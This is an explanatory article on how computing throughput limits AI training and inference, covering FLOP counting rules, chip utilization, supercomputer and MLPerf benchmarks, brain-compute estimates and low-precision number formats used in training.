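# How computing throughput limits AI training and inference

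## Operations, speed and the basic limit on an AI computation

Computing throughput is the amount of work that hardware finishes per second. In artificial intelligence, that work is mostly arithmetic, and its speed limits both how large a model a developer can train in the time available and how much output the finished model can produce. Chip makers publish a rated speed for each product, but real AI work runs well below it because of number formats, memory, networks and calculations that must wait for one another. These factors reduce performance from the best possible level, which depends on how many operations the model needs and how many the chips can perform at their maximum speed.

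### Models, tokens and chips

A language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots, is a long calculation that uses adjustable numbers called parameters, or weights. Large models have many billions of them. The model reads and writes text as tokens, each a word or a piece of a word. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) converted 16.2 billion words of web text into 22.9 billion tokens, an average of about 0.7 words per token.

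In training, a computer runs the model over a large body of text, compares the model's prediction of each next token with the actual token, and adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the error. In inference, the trained model produces output one token at a time, and its parameters stay fixed.

AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, a supplement to a scenario of AI progress, notes that most of the calculations in training and inference can run in parallel. Developers therefore use accelerators instead of ordinary processors. Accelerators, such as Nvidia's GPUs and Google's TPUs, are chips that carry out many simple operations at once.

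### FLOP and FLOP/s

A FLOP is one floating-point operation, such as an addition or multiplication of two numbers. FLOP measures an amount of computation, while FLOP/s, floating-point operations per second, measures speed. Notation in the literature is inconsistent. NVIDIA uses "teraFLOPS" for the speed of a chip, while *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper on the language model GPT-3, uses "flops" for the total work of a training run. Some papers measure work in petaflop/s-days. One petaflop/s-day is the work a machine does in a day at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, which is 8.64 × 10¹⁹ FLOP.

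A second source of error is the multiply-add. Chips usually multiply two numbers and add the product to a running sum in a single instruction, and some measuring software counts this as one operation. *Estimating training compute of deep learning models*, a guide from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI computing, counts it as two because manufacturers' speed ratings usually do too. Mixing the two conventions makes an estimate wrong by a factor of two.

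Nvidia rates its H100, a widely used accelerator, at 1,979 teraFLOP/s (trillions of operations per second) for 16-bit numbers and 3,958 for 8-bit numbers. Both figures are "with sparsity", a mode that speeds up calculations in which many of the weights are zero. University of Tübingen ML Cloud's *H100* page notes that the values without sparsity are half as large. For ordinary dense 16-bit arithmetic, the chip's peak rate is therefore 989 teraFLOP/s, or roughly 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. The peak rate is the speed the chip would reach if its arithmetic units were never idle.

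### Two operations to run, six to train

Nearly all the arithmetic in a language model is matrix multiplication. A layer of the model takes in a list of numbers that represents a token, multiplies it by a grid of weights and hands a new list to the layer above. Each weight enters this calculation once per token: the chip multiplies it by one number from the incoming list and adds the product to a sum. That makes two operations per weight. A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs has a million weights and needs two million FLOP for each token. For a whole model with N parameters, the run from input to prediction, known as the forward pass, therefore costs

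forward pass ≈ 2N FLOP per token.

Inference consists of forward passes only, so it also takes 2N operations for each token that a model reads in a prompt or writes in an answer. In this form, the rule applies to dense models, which use all their parameters for every token.

Training adds a backward pass, which finds out how each weight contributed to the error. Here every layer has two results to supply. The first is the gradient for its weights, meaning how much the error would change if each weight changed a little, and the training program uses it to adjust them. The second is the gradient for the layer's inputs, without which the layer below could not work out its own. How To Scale Your Model's *All the Transformer Math You Need to Know*, part of an online textbook that Google DeepMind researchers wrote, sets out the algebra. If A holds the inputs, B the weights and C = AB the output,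 then for an error L the chain rule gives

∂L/∂B = Aᵀ(∂L/∂C) and ∂L/∂A = (∂L/∂C)Bᵀ.

Each of these is a matrix multiplication with as many operations as AB itself. So each costs another 2N per token, the backward pass costs 4N, and a full training pass costs 6N. Over a training set of D tokens the total compute C is

C ≈ 6ND.

The lowest layer can skip the gradient for its inputs, since no layer below needs it. Updating the weights also takes some operations, but it happens only once per batch of many tokens, and Epoch AI advises that estimates can often ignore those operations.

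Kaplan and colleagues gave both rules in 2020, and they are still commonly used. For example, *ScAn-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for methods of predicting how models improve with scale, bases its estimates on the same factor of 6. With that factor, training Llama 3-70B, a Meta model with 70 billion parameters, takes 4.2 × 10¹¹ FLOP per token. Meta trained it on about 15 trillion tokens, so the total is about 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

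### Where the rules are only approximate

The largest omission is attention, the step in which the model relates each token to the earlier tokens in its context. Part of this step multiplies intermediate results by one another without using any parameters, so a count based on N leaves it out. The computation this part needs per token grows with the length of the text. *CWM* (2025), a report on a code-writing model, gives it as 6SdL FLOP per token in training, where S is the number of tokens in the sequence, d the width of the model (the length of the list that represents each token) and L the number of layers. The term in *ScAn-Bench* is twice as large because, unlike *CWM*, it does not subtract the half that goes unused when each token attends only to the tokens before it.

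Attention's share of the computation depends on the ratio of text length to model width. For a typical design, and without subtracting the unused half, How To Scale Your Model finds that attention adds S/8d to the operations in the other matrix multiplications, where S is the text length in tokens and d is the model's width. A model 8,192 wide that trains on stretches of 4,096 tokens needs about 6% more operations. At around 65,000 tokens, attention takes as much computation as everything else together, and at half a million it would take several times as much, provided that each token still attends to all the earlier ones. The GPT-3 paper left attention out of its estimate because it typically made up less than 10% of the compute for the models it covered, but an estimate for a system that reads whole books or code repositories needs to include it.

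The vocabulary causes a smaller error. A model turns each incoming token into a list of numbers by looking it up in a table, the embedding, and looking something up takes no arithmetic, although the entries count as parameters. At the other end, a final matrix turns the model's result into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and that multiplication does cost operations. Kaplan and colleagues left the embeddings out of N. According to *Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025), ignoring them can bias estimates for small models, but the effect fades with size. For models that keep the same proportions as they grow, its authors write the forward pass as

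2N (1 + σ₁·n_ctx/N^(1/3) + σ₂·n_vocab/N^(2/3)),

where n_ctx is the length of the context, n_vocab the size of the vocabulary, and σ₁ and σ₂ are constants that depend on the model's proportions. Both corrections shrink as N grows, the vocabulary's faster.

*Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022) checks the rule of six directly by adding up the operations in each part of the model and dividing the sum by 6ND. The ratio was 1.03 for a model with 73 million parameters, 1.10 at 305 million and 0.99 at 6.8 billion. An error of 10% is small compared with the uncertainties introduced later, and the rule is good enough for large models with moderate contexts. It can be badly wrong outside language models. For example, a convolutional image network applies the same weights at many positions in a picture, so it performs far more than two operations per parameter. For these networks,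 Epoch AI suggests counting two operations per connection instead.

For mixture-of-experts models, N in both rules is the number of active parameters, meaning those used to process a given token. Each layer of such a model holds many alternative blocks of weights, called experts, and a small routing step sends each token to only a few of them. A model with a trillion parameters, of which 50 billion are active for any one token, takes about 10¹¹ FLOP per token to run, the same as a dense model with 50 billion parameters.

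### What a set of chips can supply

On the hardware side the basic limit is a product of four factors:

compute available = number of chips × peak rate × utilization × time.

Utilization is the share of the hardware's peak rate that goes into the arithmetic the model requires. Multiplying peak rate, utilization and training time gives an estimate of training compute. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) accept this method for companies subject to the EU's AI Act. For some dense language models, they also accept 6ND, which is six times the number of parameters (N) times the number of training tokens (D). *Transformer Math*, a guide from the open research group EleutherAI, sets the two estimates equal, so anyone who knows all but one of the quantities can calculate the remaining one.

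Money, chip production and electric power limit the number of chips. A chip's peak rate depends on its design and on the number format. For example, the H100's rated peak is twice as high for 8-bit numbers as for 16-bit numbers. Utilization falls when arithmetic units wait for data from memory or from other chips, and Epoch AI gives 30–50% as typical of large training runs.

Improving hardware limits how long a training run is worth extending, because a run that starts later on better chips can overtake one that started earlier. *Empirical Evidence Against The Longest Training Run* describes a model that Epoch AI built in 2022 to find an upper bound on the length of runs. In the model, a developer has to deploy by a fixed date and picks the starting day that buys the most compute for the money.

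Analysts often combine the first two factors into a single unit, the H100-equivalent, when measuring large stocks of mixed hardware. Epoch AI's *AI chip sales* data calculates it by dividing a chip's peak dense 8-bit rate by the H100's, then multiplying by the number of chips. Google's TPUv7 is about 2.3 times as fast as an H100 on this measure, so a million of them equal 2.3 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer* estimates that OpenAI's whole fleet grew from 103,000 H100-equivalents in 2023 to 1.7 million in 2025. Because the unit reflects only peak 8-bit speed, two fleets with the same number of H100-equivalents can differ in memory, networks and 16-bit speed, and so in how much work they finish.

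How To Scale Your Model applies the four factors to Llama 3-70B in *Training LLaMA 3 on TPUs*. Training the model takes 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. One TPU v5p running constantly at its peak rate of 4.59 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s would need 435 years, while 8,960 chips at 40% utilization would need about 44 days.

### An invented cluster

Suppose a company has 10,000 chips with a peak rate of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s each, about the 16-bit speed of an H100. Together they have a peak of 10¹⁹ FLOP/s. The company can set them to one training run for 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds, and reaches a utilization of 35%. Then

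10,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.35 × 8.64 × 10⁶ ≈ 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

Training a dense model of 500 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens takes 6 × (5 × 10¹¹) × 10¹³ = 3 × 10²⁵ operations.

The company could divide the same budget differently, say into 100 billion parameters and 50 trillion tokens. The limit fixes only the product of N and D, and it takes experiments to find which split gives the better model. The original split has 20 tokens per parameter. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* uses one method that puts the optimal number at 20 for a model with 1 billion parameters and 26 for one with 520 billion, and another that puts it at 27 and 84. Llama 3-70B was trained on more than 200 tokens per parameter. One reason to go so far beyond the estimated optimum is that a smaller model costs less to run.

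Now let the company put the finished 500-billion-parameter model to work on the same chips. Each token costs 2N, or 10¹² FLOP. If arithmetic were the only limit and the chips ran at their full peak rate, the output would be

10¹⁹ ÷ 10¹² = 10 million tokens per second,

or 1,000 per second from each chip. At that pace the cluster would write as many tokens as its entire training set held in less than twelve days.

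This second figure is far too high because the chips also have to fetch the model's parameters from memory to produce a token, which can take much longer than the arithmetic. For the same reason, Epoch AI's Inference Performance Index compares chips by their memory and the links between chips as well as by FLOP/s.

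## What supercomputer benchmarks measure

Chip makers calculate a chip's peak rate by multiplying the operations it can finish in one clock cycle by the number of cycles per second. To find out how fast a machine works in practice, engineers run a benchmark, a standard job with a known number of operations, and divide that number by the running time. The measured speed depends heavily on the job. LineShine, a Chinese machine that leads the world ranking of supercomputers, has a peak of 2.736 exaFLOP/s (one exaFLOP/s is 10¹⁸ FLOP/s), but its benchmark speeds range from 0.022 to 7.92 exaFLOP/s.

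The TOP500 list of supercomputers has appeared every June and November since 1993. It ranks machines by their speed on a test called HPL, and its organisers also publish results for two related tests, HPCG and HPL-MxP. All three solve systems of linear equations.

### HPL: every equation contains every unknown

High-Performance Linpack (HPL) solves a dense system of n equations in n unknowns. Dense means that every unknown appears in every equation, so the coefficients fill an n × n grid. The program fills this grid with random 64-bit numbers (about 16 significant digits each) and solves the system by elimination. It subtracts a multiple of the first equation from each of the others to remove the first unknown from them. It then uses the second equation to remove the second unknown from those below, and continues until the last equation has only one unknown. Next it works back up, putting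 each value it has found into the equations above. Finally, it puts the solution into the original equations to check that the error is small.

Removing the first unknown changes almost all n² coefficients, each by one multiplication and one subtraction. The next step does the same to a grid one row and one column smaller. The sum n² + (n − 1)² + … comes to about n³/3, and with two operations each time the total is

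operations ≈ 2n³/3.

The HPL speed is this count, plus a much smaller term in n², divided by the running time.

HPL suits big machines well because the work grows with n³ and the data only with n², so operators choose an n that fills most of the memory. With n at 20 million, the coefficients take up 3.2 petabytes. The elimination requires 5.3 × 10²¹ operations, about 13 million per coefficient, and would take LineShine roughly 40 minutes. The program handles the columns in blocks, which turns most of the work into multiplications of large matrices. A chip can then use each number in a block many times before it needs the next block.

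Supercomputers fall short of their peak throughput on HPL. LineShine reached 2.198 exaFLOP/s, about 80% of its peak, according to TOP500's *LineShine Debuts at No. 1* (2026). Among American machines, El Capitan reaches about 64% of its peak, Frontier about 66%, and Aurora only 51%. These percentages are slightly imprecise because TOP500 calculates peaks from advertised clock rates, and some processors can run faster than advertised.

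### HPCG: little arithmetic for each number fetched

Unlike HPL, many scientific programs solve sparse systems of equations, in which nearly all the coefficients are zero. In a simulation of heat flow, for example, the temperature at one point depends directly only on the temperatures at the points next to it. The High-Performance Conjugate Gradient benchmark (HPCG) builds a sparse system from a three-dimensional grid in which each point has at most 26 neighbours, so each equation has at most 27 nonzero coefficients, even if there are billions of equations.

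HPCG starts from a guess and improves it in rounds. Elimination would be wasteful because it would replace many of the matrix's zeros with new numbers. In each round, HPCG multiplies the sparse matrix by a list of values, adds up results from the whole machine to calculate the direction and distance to move the guess, and moves it. Solving the problem roughly on coarser versions of the grid speeds this up. HPCG also uses 64-bit arithmetic.

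The chip reuses the data it fetches less often than it does in HPL. In the multiplication, each coefficient is used for one multiplication and one addition. The chip doesn't need it again until a later pass over the matrix, and by then other data has usually replaced it in the chip's small, fast memory, so the chip must fetch it again. A coefficient takes 8 bytes, and a common storage scheme uses another 4 bytes to record its position. The chip therefore performs only two operations for every 12 bytes it fetches, and most of its arithmetic units sit idle waiting for data. The sums across the machine add further delay because no processor can continue until it receives the total.

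LineShine also leads this test, with 22.00 petaFLOP/s, or 0.8% of its peak. HPL speed is a poor guide to performance on such work. In TOP500's *HPCG* (2026), the Japanese machine Fugaku reaches 16.00 petaFLOP/s and Aurora 5.61, although Aurora is more than twice as fast as Fugaku on HPL. Fugaku's processors can fetch much more data than Aurora's for each operation they can perform.

### HPL-MxP: a rough answer, then repairs

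HPL-MxP (MxP stands for mixed precision) solves a dense system of equations, as HPL does, but uses shorter numbers for part of the calculation because chips process them faster. The program does the elimination, which takes most of the computation, in a short format, often 16 bits. This gives an answer with only a few correct digits. The program then puts that answer into the original equations in 64-bit arithmetic, measures the error, and reuses the elimination to calculate a correction. It repeats these steps until the answer is as accurate as HPL's.

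A single equation shows why this works. Suppose 3.1416x = 10, and the machine can store 1/3.1416 only as 0.318. Its first answer is x = 3.18. In exact arithmetic, 3.1416 × 3.18 is 9.990288, which is 0.009712 short of 10. Multiplying that shortfall by 0.318 gives a correction of 0.003088, and the new answer, 3.183088, differs from the true one by about three millionths. Each further round would reduce the error about a thousandfold. For a large system, a round of correction takes a number of operations proportional to n², far fewer than the elimination, which takes a number proportional to n³. HPL-MxP calculates speed by dividing the same operation count that HPL uses by the total time, including corrections.

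LineShine's result is 7.92 exaFLOP/s. It can exceed the machine's "peak" of 2.736 because that peak is for 64-bit numbers only.

### One machine, four speeds

The peaks below come from the June table of TOP500 (2026), and all speeds are in exaFLOP/s. They were still current in November because that month's list showed no change among the ten leading systems (TOP500, 2026).

| Machine | 64-bit peak | HPL | HPL-MxP | HPCG |
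|---|---|---|---|---|
| LineShine | 2.736 | 2.198 | 7.92 | 0.0220 |
| El Capitan | 2.821 | 1.809 | 16.7 | 0.0174 |
| Frontier | 2.056 | 1.353 | 11.4 | 0.0141 |
| Aurora | 1.980 | 1.012 | 11.6 | 0.0056 |

LineShine's four speeds are all correct because each reflects a different limit. The peak is the speed the machine would reach if its 64-bit arithmetic units were never idle. HPL keeps those units busy most of the time. HPCG mainly tests how fast data can reach them, and HPL-MxP lets the machine do most of the work in a number format it handles faster. LineShine is 360 times as fast on its best benchmark as on its worst, and Aurora is about 2,000 times as fast.

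LineShine gains less from low-precision arithmetic than its rivals. It is 3.6 times as fast on HPL-MxP as on HPL, compared with 9.2 times for El Capitan and 11.5 times for Aurora, because it uses only ordinary processors, with no accelerators for low-precision arithmetic. LineShine is the fastest machine in the world on HPL but only fourth on HPL-MxP, the test closest to the arithmetic of AI training. In June, The Express Tribune (2026) reported experts' view that LineShine's first place may be better evidence of China's wish to be self-sufficient than of its position in AI.

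Lux is the opposite kind of machine. It opened to scientific users at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee in November 2026, and it has more than 4,000 accelerators from the American chip maker AMD. TechRadar's *AMD opens up its new Lux supercomputer* (2026) gives its HPL speed as 220.79 petaFLOP/s, enough for 14th place. The Oak Ridge Leadership Computing Facility (OLCF), which operates the machine, rates it at 317 petaFLOP/s for 64-bit numbers, 20 exaFLOP/s for 8-bit and 40 exaFLOP/s for 4-bit. The 8-bit rating is 91 times the HPL result:

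20,000 ÷ 220.79 ≈ (20,000 ÷ 317) × (317 ÷ 220.79) ≈ 63 × 1.44 ≈ 91.

Lux's 8-bit rating is 63 times its 64-bit peak, which accounts for nearly all of the gap. The remaining factor of 1.44 is the difference between its 64-bit peak and its HPL result. LineShine is ten times as fast as Lux on HPL. But if Lux reached 40% of its 8-bit rating in training, which is within the typical range for large runs, it would run at 8 exaFLOP/s, about the same as LineShine on HPL-MxP. This comparison is rough because the Lux figure is a guess and LineShine's was measured, but it shows that a tenfold lead on HPL need not carry over to AI.

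### From a benchmark speed to a training run

Suppose LineShine worked at its HPL-MxP speed for 100 days. It would perform

7.92 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s × 8.64 × 10⁶ s ≈ 6.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

Llama 3.1 405B, a 2024 Meta model with 405 billion parameters, took roughly 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train. So the top system on the TOP500, running nothing else for 100 days, would supply less than twice that amount. This estimate depends heavily on the benchmark used. At its HPL speed, the system would supply 1.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP in the same period, half of what Llama needed, and at its HPCG speed it would supply about 0.5% of what Llama needed.

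HPL-MxP is the most sensible choice of the three, but 6.8 × 10²⁵ is still an upper estimate. The benchmark works through one enormous matrix, so each chip does a lot of arithmetic for every number it receives. Training consists of many smaller multiplications and updates the model after every batch, and the chips have to exchange gradients for each update. Some steps between the multiplications reuse little data, as HPCG does. HPL-MxP can also do nearly all its work in a short number format because later steps correct the rounding errors. Training has no such correction at the end, so developers usually keep some of the calculation in longer formats, which run more slowly. Finally, a benchmark result is the best that engineers could get from a well-tuned machine over a short time, while a 100-day run loses time to hardware failures and restarts.

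It is hard to say how much slower training would run than the HPL-MxP benchmark. The usual utilization of 30–50% is a share of peak speed, and the HPL-MxP speed is already below LineShine's low-precision peak, so applying that utilization to it would count some of the losses twice. If training ran at 56% of the benchmark speed, the 100 days would be just enough to train Llama 3.1 405B.

### MLPerf Training: timing the training itself

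MLPerf Training, organised by the industry consortium MLCommons, avoids this conversion by measuring how long machines take to train models. Each test specifies a model, a training dataset and a quality target, such as a given error on text the model has not seen. Entrants train the model, check it at intervals and stop the clock when it reaches the target. The result is in minutes rather than FLOP/s.

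An entrant can raise a machine's FLOP/s by using shorter numbers or by processing more text between updates, but if the model then learns less from each token, it needs more tokens to reach the target and the advantage shrinks. Entrants still use very short formats where these don't slow learning too much. In the June 2026 round, some of them trained partly in 4-bit numbers, according to Hardwareluxx's *MLPerf Training v6.0*, and the results listed the number format for the first time.

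The latest round, v6.1 of November 2026, has seven tests, which cover language models, reinforcement learning, image generation and product recommendation. The largest test uses DeepSeek-V3, a mixture-of-experts model with 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are used for each token (MLCommons, 2026). The table below gives results for this test from NVIDIA (2026) and Hardwareluxx's *MLPerf Training v6.1*. The last column is the number of chips multiplied by the time in minutes.

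| Accelerator | Chips | Minutes | Chip-minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia Vera Rubin | 256 | 16.12 | 4,100 |
| Nvidia Vera Rubin | 1,024 | 4.14 | 4,200 |
| Nvidia GB300 | 1,024 | 8.03 | 8,200 |
| Nvidia GB300 | 8,192 | 1.53 | 12,500 |
| Google TPU7x | 8,192 | 1.70 | 13,900 |
| Nvidia GB300 | 10,240 | 1.38 | 14,100 |

If chips worked together without loss, the chip-minutes needed for a job would stay the same as chips were added. They stay nearly constant between 256 and 1,024 chips for Vera Rubin, Nvidia's newest accelerator. With the older GB300, ten times as many chips finish the job only 5.8 times as fast and use 72% more chip-minutes. A FLOP/s rating for the whole cluster would not show that loss, because it is the sum of the individual chips' ratings.

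One chip's advantage over another varies by test. NVIDIA reports that Vera Rubin delivers twice the performance of the GB300 per chip on the DeepSeek-V3 test, but only 1.4 times on the recommendation and reinforcement-learning tests. Software also affects performance. Hardwareluxx reports that performance on unchanged hardware has improved since earlier results by about 20% for AMD and by 20% to 85% for NVIDIA, depending on the model.

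MLPerf training tests cover only a small part of a model's training, so their times don't show how long a company needs to train a finished model. In the June round, NVIDIA (2026) reported 7.07 minutes for the test on Llama 3.1 405B with 8,192 chips. If those chips had done all 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations of the model's full training in that time, each would have worked at about 10¹⁹ FLOP/s, or about 11,000 times the H100's 16-bit peak. For another test, on a model with 21 billion parameters, MLCommons says it chose a "representative sliver" of training to keep the cost down. Such short runs also leave out the failures and interruptions that would occur over several months of training.

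Companies choose which tests to enter, too. AMD's chips have no results on DeepSeek-V3, and their largest entry in v6.1 used 128 accelerators.

### Machines missing from the list

The TOP500 has the same weakness on a larger scale. Participation is voluntary, and some owners of large machines have long stayed away. The Next Platform's *Modest HPC Centers Drive Top500 Supercomputer Rankings This Time Around* (2025) names China's national laboratories and the National Center for Supercomputing Applications in Illinois. China's LineShine joined the list in June 2026, but no other large Chinese system has followed.

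The bigger gap in the TOP500 list is now its coverage of commercial AI systems. Only 27 of the 500 machines in the November 2026 edition are new, the fewest ever, compared with 45 new machines a year earlier. The combined HPL speed of all 500 rose by 4.4% in six months to 19.57 exaFLOP/s, according to Tom's Hardware's *China retains fastest supercomputer in the world crown*. At that pace, it would grow about 9% a year. Epoch AI estimated in February 2026 that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter was growing 2.5-fold a year.

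The buyers of new chips have changed, so the standstill at the top of the list does not mean that chips have stopped improving or selling. ITPro's *The AI data center boom is sapping the strength of the Top500* (2026) links the shortage of new entries to the large AI companies, whose purchases have made memory and other parts hard to get. Most of these companies do not submit results and have little reason to, since an HPL run takes a machine away from paying work and produces a 64-bit score that is of little use to people who train language models. Microsoft's Eagle, an H100 system in seventh place, is a rare exception in the top ten.

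The TOP500 greatly understates how much compute is available for AI. Lux, which ranks 14th on the list, has 20 exaFLOP/s in 8-bit arithmetic, equal to about 10,000 H100s. The two largest AI sites that Epoch AI tracks, SpaceX's Colossus 2 and OpenAI's Stargate Abilene, together have the equivalent of 2.12 million H100s, about 210 times as much as Lux, yet neither is in the top ten.

### Comparisons with the brain

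Before large language models, forecasters used supercomputer speeds to predict when machines would match human intelligence. They estimated how many operations per second the brain performs and asked when computers would reach that number.

In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998), the roboticist Hans Moravec estimated that the retina detects edges and motion at about a million places, ten times a second. A robot vision program needed about 100 instructions per detection, so matching the retina would take 10⁹ instructions per second. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so Moravec put the whole brain at 10¹⁴ instructions per second and expected cheap machines to reach that speed in the 2020s. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), the futurist Ray Kurzweil estimated that it would take 10¹⁶ calculations per second to reproduce what the brain's regions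 do, and 10¹⁹ to simulate its neurons and their connections in detail.

LineShine's results show how loose such comparisons are. By Kurzweil's estimate of 10¹⁶, it is 220 times as fast as a brain on HPL but only about twice as fast on HPCG. By his estimate of 10¹⁹, it is slower than a brain on every benchmark. By Moravec's estimate, one H100 at its 16-bit peak matches ten brains. Forecasts also often treat an instruction, a "calculation" and a floating-point operation as the same thing, though they are different.

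*Brain performance in TEPS* (AI Impacts, 2015) proposes comparing brains and computers by communication instead of arithmetic. TEPS, or traversed edges per second, is the unit of Graph500, a benchmark in which a computer starts at one point of a huge network and follows the links, or edges, until it has reached every point it can. This takes hardly any arithmetic, and nearly all the time goes into moving small pieces of data between distant parts of memory. For the brain, the paper counts each signal that crosses a synapse, the junction between two neurons, as one traversed edge. The brain has 1.8 to 3.2 × 10¹⁴ synapses, and its neurons fire 0.1 to 2 times a second on average, which gives 1.8 × 10¹³ to 6.4 × 10¹⁴ TEPS. The best computer on Graph500 at the time reached 2.3 × 10¹³ TEPS, so the brain was between about equally fast and about 30 times as fast.

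This method has the advantage that it avoids guessing how much arithmetic a neuron does. It still depends on average firing rates, which are uncertain by a factor of 20 in this estimate alone, and it assumes that signaling between neurons limits the brain. If much of the useful work happens inside neurons, a count of signals leaves it out.

Estimates in FLOP/s have a deeper problem, because nobody knows which details of the brain's chemistry and electricity matter for thinking. A model that treats a synapse as one multiplication needs far fewer operations than one that simulates the molecules in it. AI Impacts found published estimates ranging from 10¹² to 10²⁸ FLOP/s. Moravec's method has a different weakness. It assumes that the rest of the brain does as much computing for its size as the retina, and that 1990s vision programs were about as efficient as possible.

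Joseph Carlsmith reviewed the evidence in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), a report for the foundation Open Philanthropy. He thought it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is enough to do the brain's tasks as well as the brain does. One H100 has about that peak speed at 16-bit precision. His estimate assumes that someone has the right software, which he warned might be very hard to create.

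## What limits the speed of a single chip

The H100's ratings range from 989 to 3,958 teraFLOP/s, depending on the number format and whether they include sparsity. Even the lowest rating assumes that data reach the arithmetic units without delay and that the chip can stay at full clock speed, and neither is always true.

### How a few bits store a number

Floating-point formats work like scientific notation. One bit holds the sign, several hold the exponent, which sets the rough size of the number, and the rest hold the mantissa, which supplies its digits. BF16, the usual 16-bit format in training, has 8 exponent bits and 7 mantissa bits. It covers nearly the same range as a 32-bit number, but neighbouring values are up to 0.8% apart. The 8-bit format E4M3 has 4 exponent bits and 3 mantissa bits, while E5M2, also 8-bit, has 5 and 2, which gives it a wider range but less precision. The 4-bit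 format E2M1 can represent only 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4, 6 and their negatives.

Weights and gradients span a far wider range than that, so small blocks of numbers share a scale factor. *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (Nvidia, 2025) describes NVFP4, a 4-bit format in which 16 numbers share an 8-bit scale and a 32-bit scale applies to the whole matrix. Suppose the largest number in a block is 0.030. A scale of 0.005 turns it into 6, the top of the range. Another number in the block, 0.011, becomes 2.2, which rounds to 2 and reads back as 0.010. A third, 0.001, becomes 0.2 and rounds to zero. Smaller blocks work better because one unusually large number can cause the small numbers in its block to round to zero. MXFP4, another 4-bit format, uses blocks of 32 and allows only powers of two as scales. The smallest power of two that keeps 0.030 within range is about 0.0078, which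 turns 0.030 into 3.84 and leaves the value 6 unused.

Chips can process shorter numbers faster because they need less circuitry for each one. To multiply two mantissas, a chip combines every bit of one with every bit of the other, so the multiplier's size grows roughly with the square of their length. BF16 has eight significant bits, including a leading 1 that the format does not store, so multiplying two BF16 mantissas involves 64 pairs of bits. E4M3 needs 16 pairs and E2M1 needs four. Halving the length of each number also lets the same wires carry twice as many numbers.

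The actual gain depends on how designers divide up the chip. On Blackwell, the Nvidia generation after the H100's, 8-bit arithmetic is twice as fast as 16-bit, and 6-bit is no faster than 8-bit. The 4-bit formats run four times as fast as BF16 on the GB200 and six times as fast on the later GB300. Other formats can get slower from one chip to the next. *Matching Workloads to Blackwell* (Zand, Nguyen and Runesha, 2026) compares the B200 with the newer B300, both Blackwell GPUs. Nvidia's ratings for 64-bit arithmetic fall from about 37 teraFLOP/s on the B200 to 1.25 on the B300, and the main step of a materials-physics program that needs 64-bit numbers ran 16 times slower on the B300. A cluster of B300s would therefore do badly on HPL, even if it trained language models well.

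### Ratings with sparsity

Nvidia's sparse mode requires at least two zeros in every group of four weights. The chip stores only the other two weights and their positions, and it skips the multiplications by zero, so it processes the group in half the time. Nvidia counts the skipped operations as if the chip had performed them, which doubles the chip's rated throughput.

Weights in an ordinary training run do not fall into this pattern, so a developer would have to force half of them to zero and accept any effect on the model. Even then, the full doubling isn't certain. *Dissecting the NVIDIA Hopper Architecture through Microbenchmarking and Multiple Level Analysis* (2025) found that one set of sparse instructions on H100-generation chips may not make full use of the hardware. Sparse and dense ratings are easy to confuse on data sheets because the sparsity footnote may apply to only some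 rows. On the sheet that Zand and colleagues consulted, it covers the formats from 4-bit up to TF32, a shortened 32-bit format, but not the 64-bit row.

### How short the numbers can get in training

Training is sensitive to rounding because it adds up many small corrections. Developers therefore use shorter numbers only in the large matrix multiplications, where most of the arithmetic takes place, and keep a master copy of the weights in 32 bits.

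DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, trained the 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-V3 this way in 8 bits on 14.8 trillion tokens. According to its 2024 technical report, each 128 × 128 block of weights shares a scale, as does each strip of 128 intermediate results. The chips it used add up 8-bit products with limited precision, so the program moves each partial sum to a 32-bit register after every 128 products. Attention, the embeddings and the final output matrix stay in longer formats. DeepSeek first tested the method on two smaller models.

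Training in 4 bits needs more precautions. The NVFP4 report trained a 12-billion-parameter model and compared it with an 8-bit version. It kept about 15% of the network's layers in 16 bits, mostly the last ones, because training broke down when every layer used 4 bits. It also rounded gradients up or down at random, with probabilities that keep the average correct, so that errors do not build up in one direction. For example, 2.2 becomes 2 in 80% of cases and 3 in 20%. Before rounding, it mixed the numbers in each small group with a reversible transformation, which spreads an outlier over its neighbours.

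Agrusa, Panferov and colleagues (2026), in *What Matters for NVFP4 Training?*, tested variations on this recipe. Their best version still needed the 16-bit layers. Without them, an 8-billion-parameter model trained normally for 300 billion tokens and then diverged, meaning its error shot up. They also found that the ranking of the recipes did not settle until well past 150 billion tokens and that weaker recipes often looked better at the start, so short trials of a number format are poor evidence about long runs.

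The largest 4-bit training run so far produced *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), an Nvidia mixture-of-experts model. Training a second version entirely in 16 bits for comparison would have cost too much, so Nvidia took copies of the model after 5, 10 and 16 trillion tokens and trained each for another 74 billion tokens in 16 bits. The table shows how much higher the loss (the prediction error that training reduces) was in 4 bits than in 16.

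| Result | Format | Parameters | Tokens | Extra loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's trials | 8-bit | 16 billion | 1.33 trillion | under 0.25% against 16-bit |
| DeepSeek's trials | 8-bit | 230 billion | 0.9 trillion | under 0.25% against 16-bit |
| *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* | 4-bit | 12 billion | 10 trillion | under 1%, then just over 1.5%, against 8-bit |
| Agrusa and colleagues | 4-bit | 8 billion | 1 trillion | under 1.2% against 16-bit |
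| Agrusa and colleagues | 4-bit | 30 billion (3 billion active) | 1 trillion | under 0.81% against 16-bit |
| *Nemotron 3 Ultra* | 4-bit | 550 billion (55 billion active) | 20 trillion | under 0.4% on average against the 16-bit copies |

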